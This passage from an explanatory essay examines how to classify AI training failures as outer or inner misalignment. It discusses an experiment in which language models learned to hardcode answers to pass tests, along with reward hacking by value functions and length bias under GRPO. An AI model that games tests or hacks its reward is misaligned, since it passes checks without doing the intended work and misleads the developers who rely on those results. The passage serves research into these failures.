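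Steven Byrnes agrees with the title of Turner's essay but defends the division for one kind of system, a reinforcement learning agent that makes plans and uses a learned value function to estimate how good each one is. The agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on what it thinks. A game-playing agent, for example, might get +1 for checkmate and −1 for being checkmated. In such an agent, both gaps have a definite location. The outer gap is between the designer's intention and the reward code, and the inner gap is between the reward code and the value function.

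Byrnes calls a failure outer if the agent was ever rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and inner if it was rewarded only for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons, as in both versions of the quiz. This distinction helps developers decide what to change. Once a reward perfectly tracks good behaviour, replacing it with another reward based on behaviour can only make things worse, so developers have to change something else, such as the training environment.

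Byrnes acknowledges that the defence has limits. If developers also reward an agent for its thoughts, the two categories can blur. Perfect inner alignment isn't desirable in these agents, because a value function that predicted reward perfectly would give a very high value to hacking the reward. Byrnes doesn't expect outer and inner failures to have separate solutions, and suggests that tools for reading a model's internal activity could help with both. The division also doesn't apply neatly to language models trained with GRPO, which has no separate value function to compare with the reward.

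### Three cases

The goblin habit, hardcoded test answers and the length bias in GRPO show that whether a failure counts as outer or inner can depend heavily on the definition used. The table separates the forms of the goblin and hardcoding cases that are easy to classify from those that are hard.

| Failure | Score test | Feedback test | Cause test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins with the Nerdy prompt | Outer | Outer | Outer |
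| Goblins without it | Depends which reward one applies | Outer | Mixed |
| Hardcoding that earned reward | Outer | Outer | Outer |
| Hardcoding after training only on honest code | Inner | Depends whether the reasoning counts | Neither |
| Longer wrong answers under GRPO | Inner, or lack of ability | Depends whether "feedback" means scores or updates | Neither |

The goblins in ordinary conversations are hard to classify with the score test because the Nerdy reward was never used to score those conversations. If it were applied to them anyway, the failure would probably count as outer. Under the feedback test, the failure is outer because some of the feedback was bad, even though that feedback was for a different kind of conversation. Under the cause test, the biased reward, the shared parameters and the reused answers all contributed. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered the training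 data, and it could not have known from the label "outer" that both steps were necessary.

Hardcoding is usually easy to classify, since the tests reward it. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes a much harder case. Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems and test cases, one of which was wrong, so only a program with a special case for the faulty test could pass them all. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests even this way, and it did so 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them without that prompt.

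The fine-tuned model hardcoded answers to new problems from the same set significantly more often than the original model did, and nearly as often as a model trained only on hardcoded solutions with the prompt left in. Training on honest solutions with the prompt left in made hardcoding less common.

The likely explanation is that the final code was honest but the reasoning before it often focused on the tests. Half of the reasoning samples mentioned test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training without the prompt taught the model to reason this way unasked, which sometimes leads to hardcoding. Training on the same data also increased hardcoding in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hardcoded often, it reduced hardcoding, but by less than ordinary training did.

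If the feedback test covers only the code, every training example was good and this failure is inner. But unlike the CoinRun agents when the coin moved, the model didn't meet a new kind of problem. If the test also covers the reasoning, some of the examples were bad and the failure is outer. The cause test doesn't obviously cover a change of prompt, which is neither an incorrect reward nor an inductive bias.

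Turner, who suggested the experiment, counts it as a success for the view that training strengthens whatever computations led to an answer. The experiment supports that view for reasoning the model writes down, but it is weaker evidence about hidden computations. Gradient descent makes a text more likely by whatever change is easiest, and that change may not involve the computation that first produced the text. Azarbal and colleagues say changed prompts are almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, and they tested only one kind of coding task.

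In the length case, the grader scores all wrong answers alike, but GRPO divides by length and so penalises long ones less per token. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO tended to be considerably longer than right ones. Hard questions may also lead to long wrong answers, so the difference alone doesn't prove that dividing by length caused it.

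Changing the update rule can even reverse the effect while the reward stays the same. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that answers tend to get shorter under GSPO, which also divides by length. GSPO ignores many more tokens when it clips updates, and correct answers come to dominate the tokens that remain. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours shorter ones.

The scores in this case are correct, but the updates computed from them are skewed, so the result of the feedback test depends on whether the scores or the updates count as feedback. Some researchers would call any bias introduced by the optimisation process inner misalignment. Under Ngo's way of measuring causes, the failure could instead be outer, because developers might offset the division with a reward that penalises long wrong answers more heavily. That reward would compensate for the fault in the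 update rule without correcting it.

A more useful question here is which pressure strengthened the behaviour and whether anyone intended it. The pressure towards long answers came from a division by length that programmers probably carried over from pretraining code, and the direct remedy is to remove it. The goblins came from at least two pressures, a biased reward and reused answers, and OpenAI intended neither to favour creatures. In the honest-code experiment, changing the prompt strengthened the hardcoding. Azarbal and colleagues changed it deliberately to see whether this would produce a reward hacker, so the pressure was designed. A company that removed a prompt for convenience could create the same pressure by accident, and would have less reason to check for the result.

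These questions can be hard to answer because causes can interact, and finding them takes experiments that developers may not have run. OpenAI published no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, and Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the honest code with the reasoning removed. Knowing the pressure also doesn't establish the model's motive. In both versions of the quiz, the developers rewarded useful pull requests and nobody intended the farms. Only the deceptive version includes the system's reason for writing useful code, and a developer would need to know that reason to judge what the system might do next.
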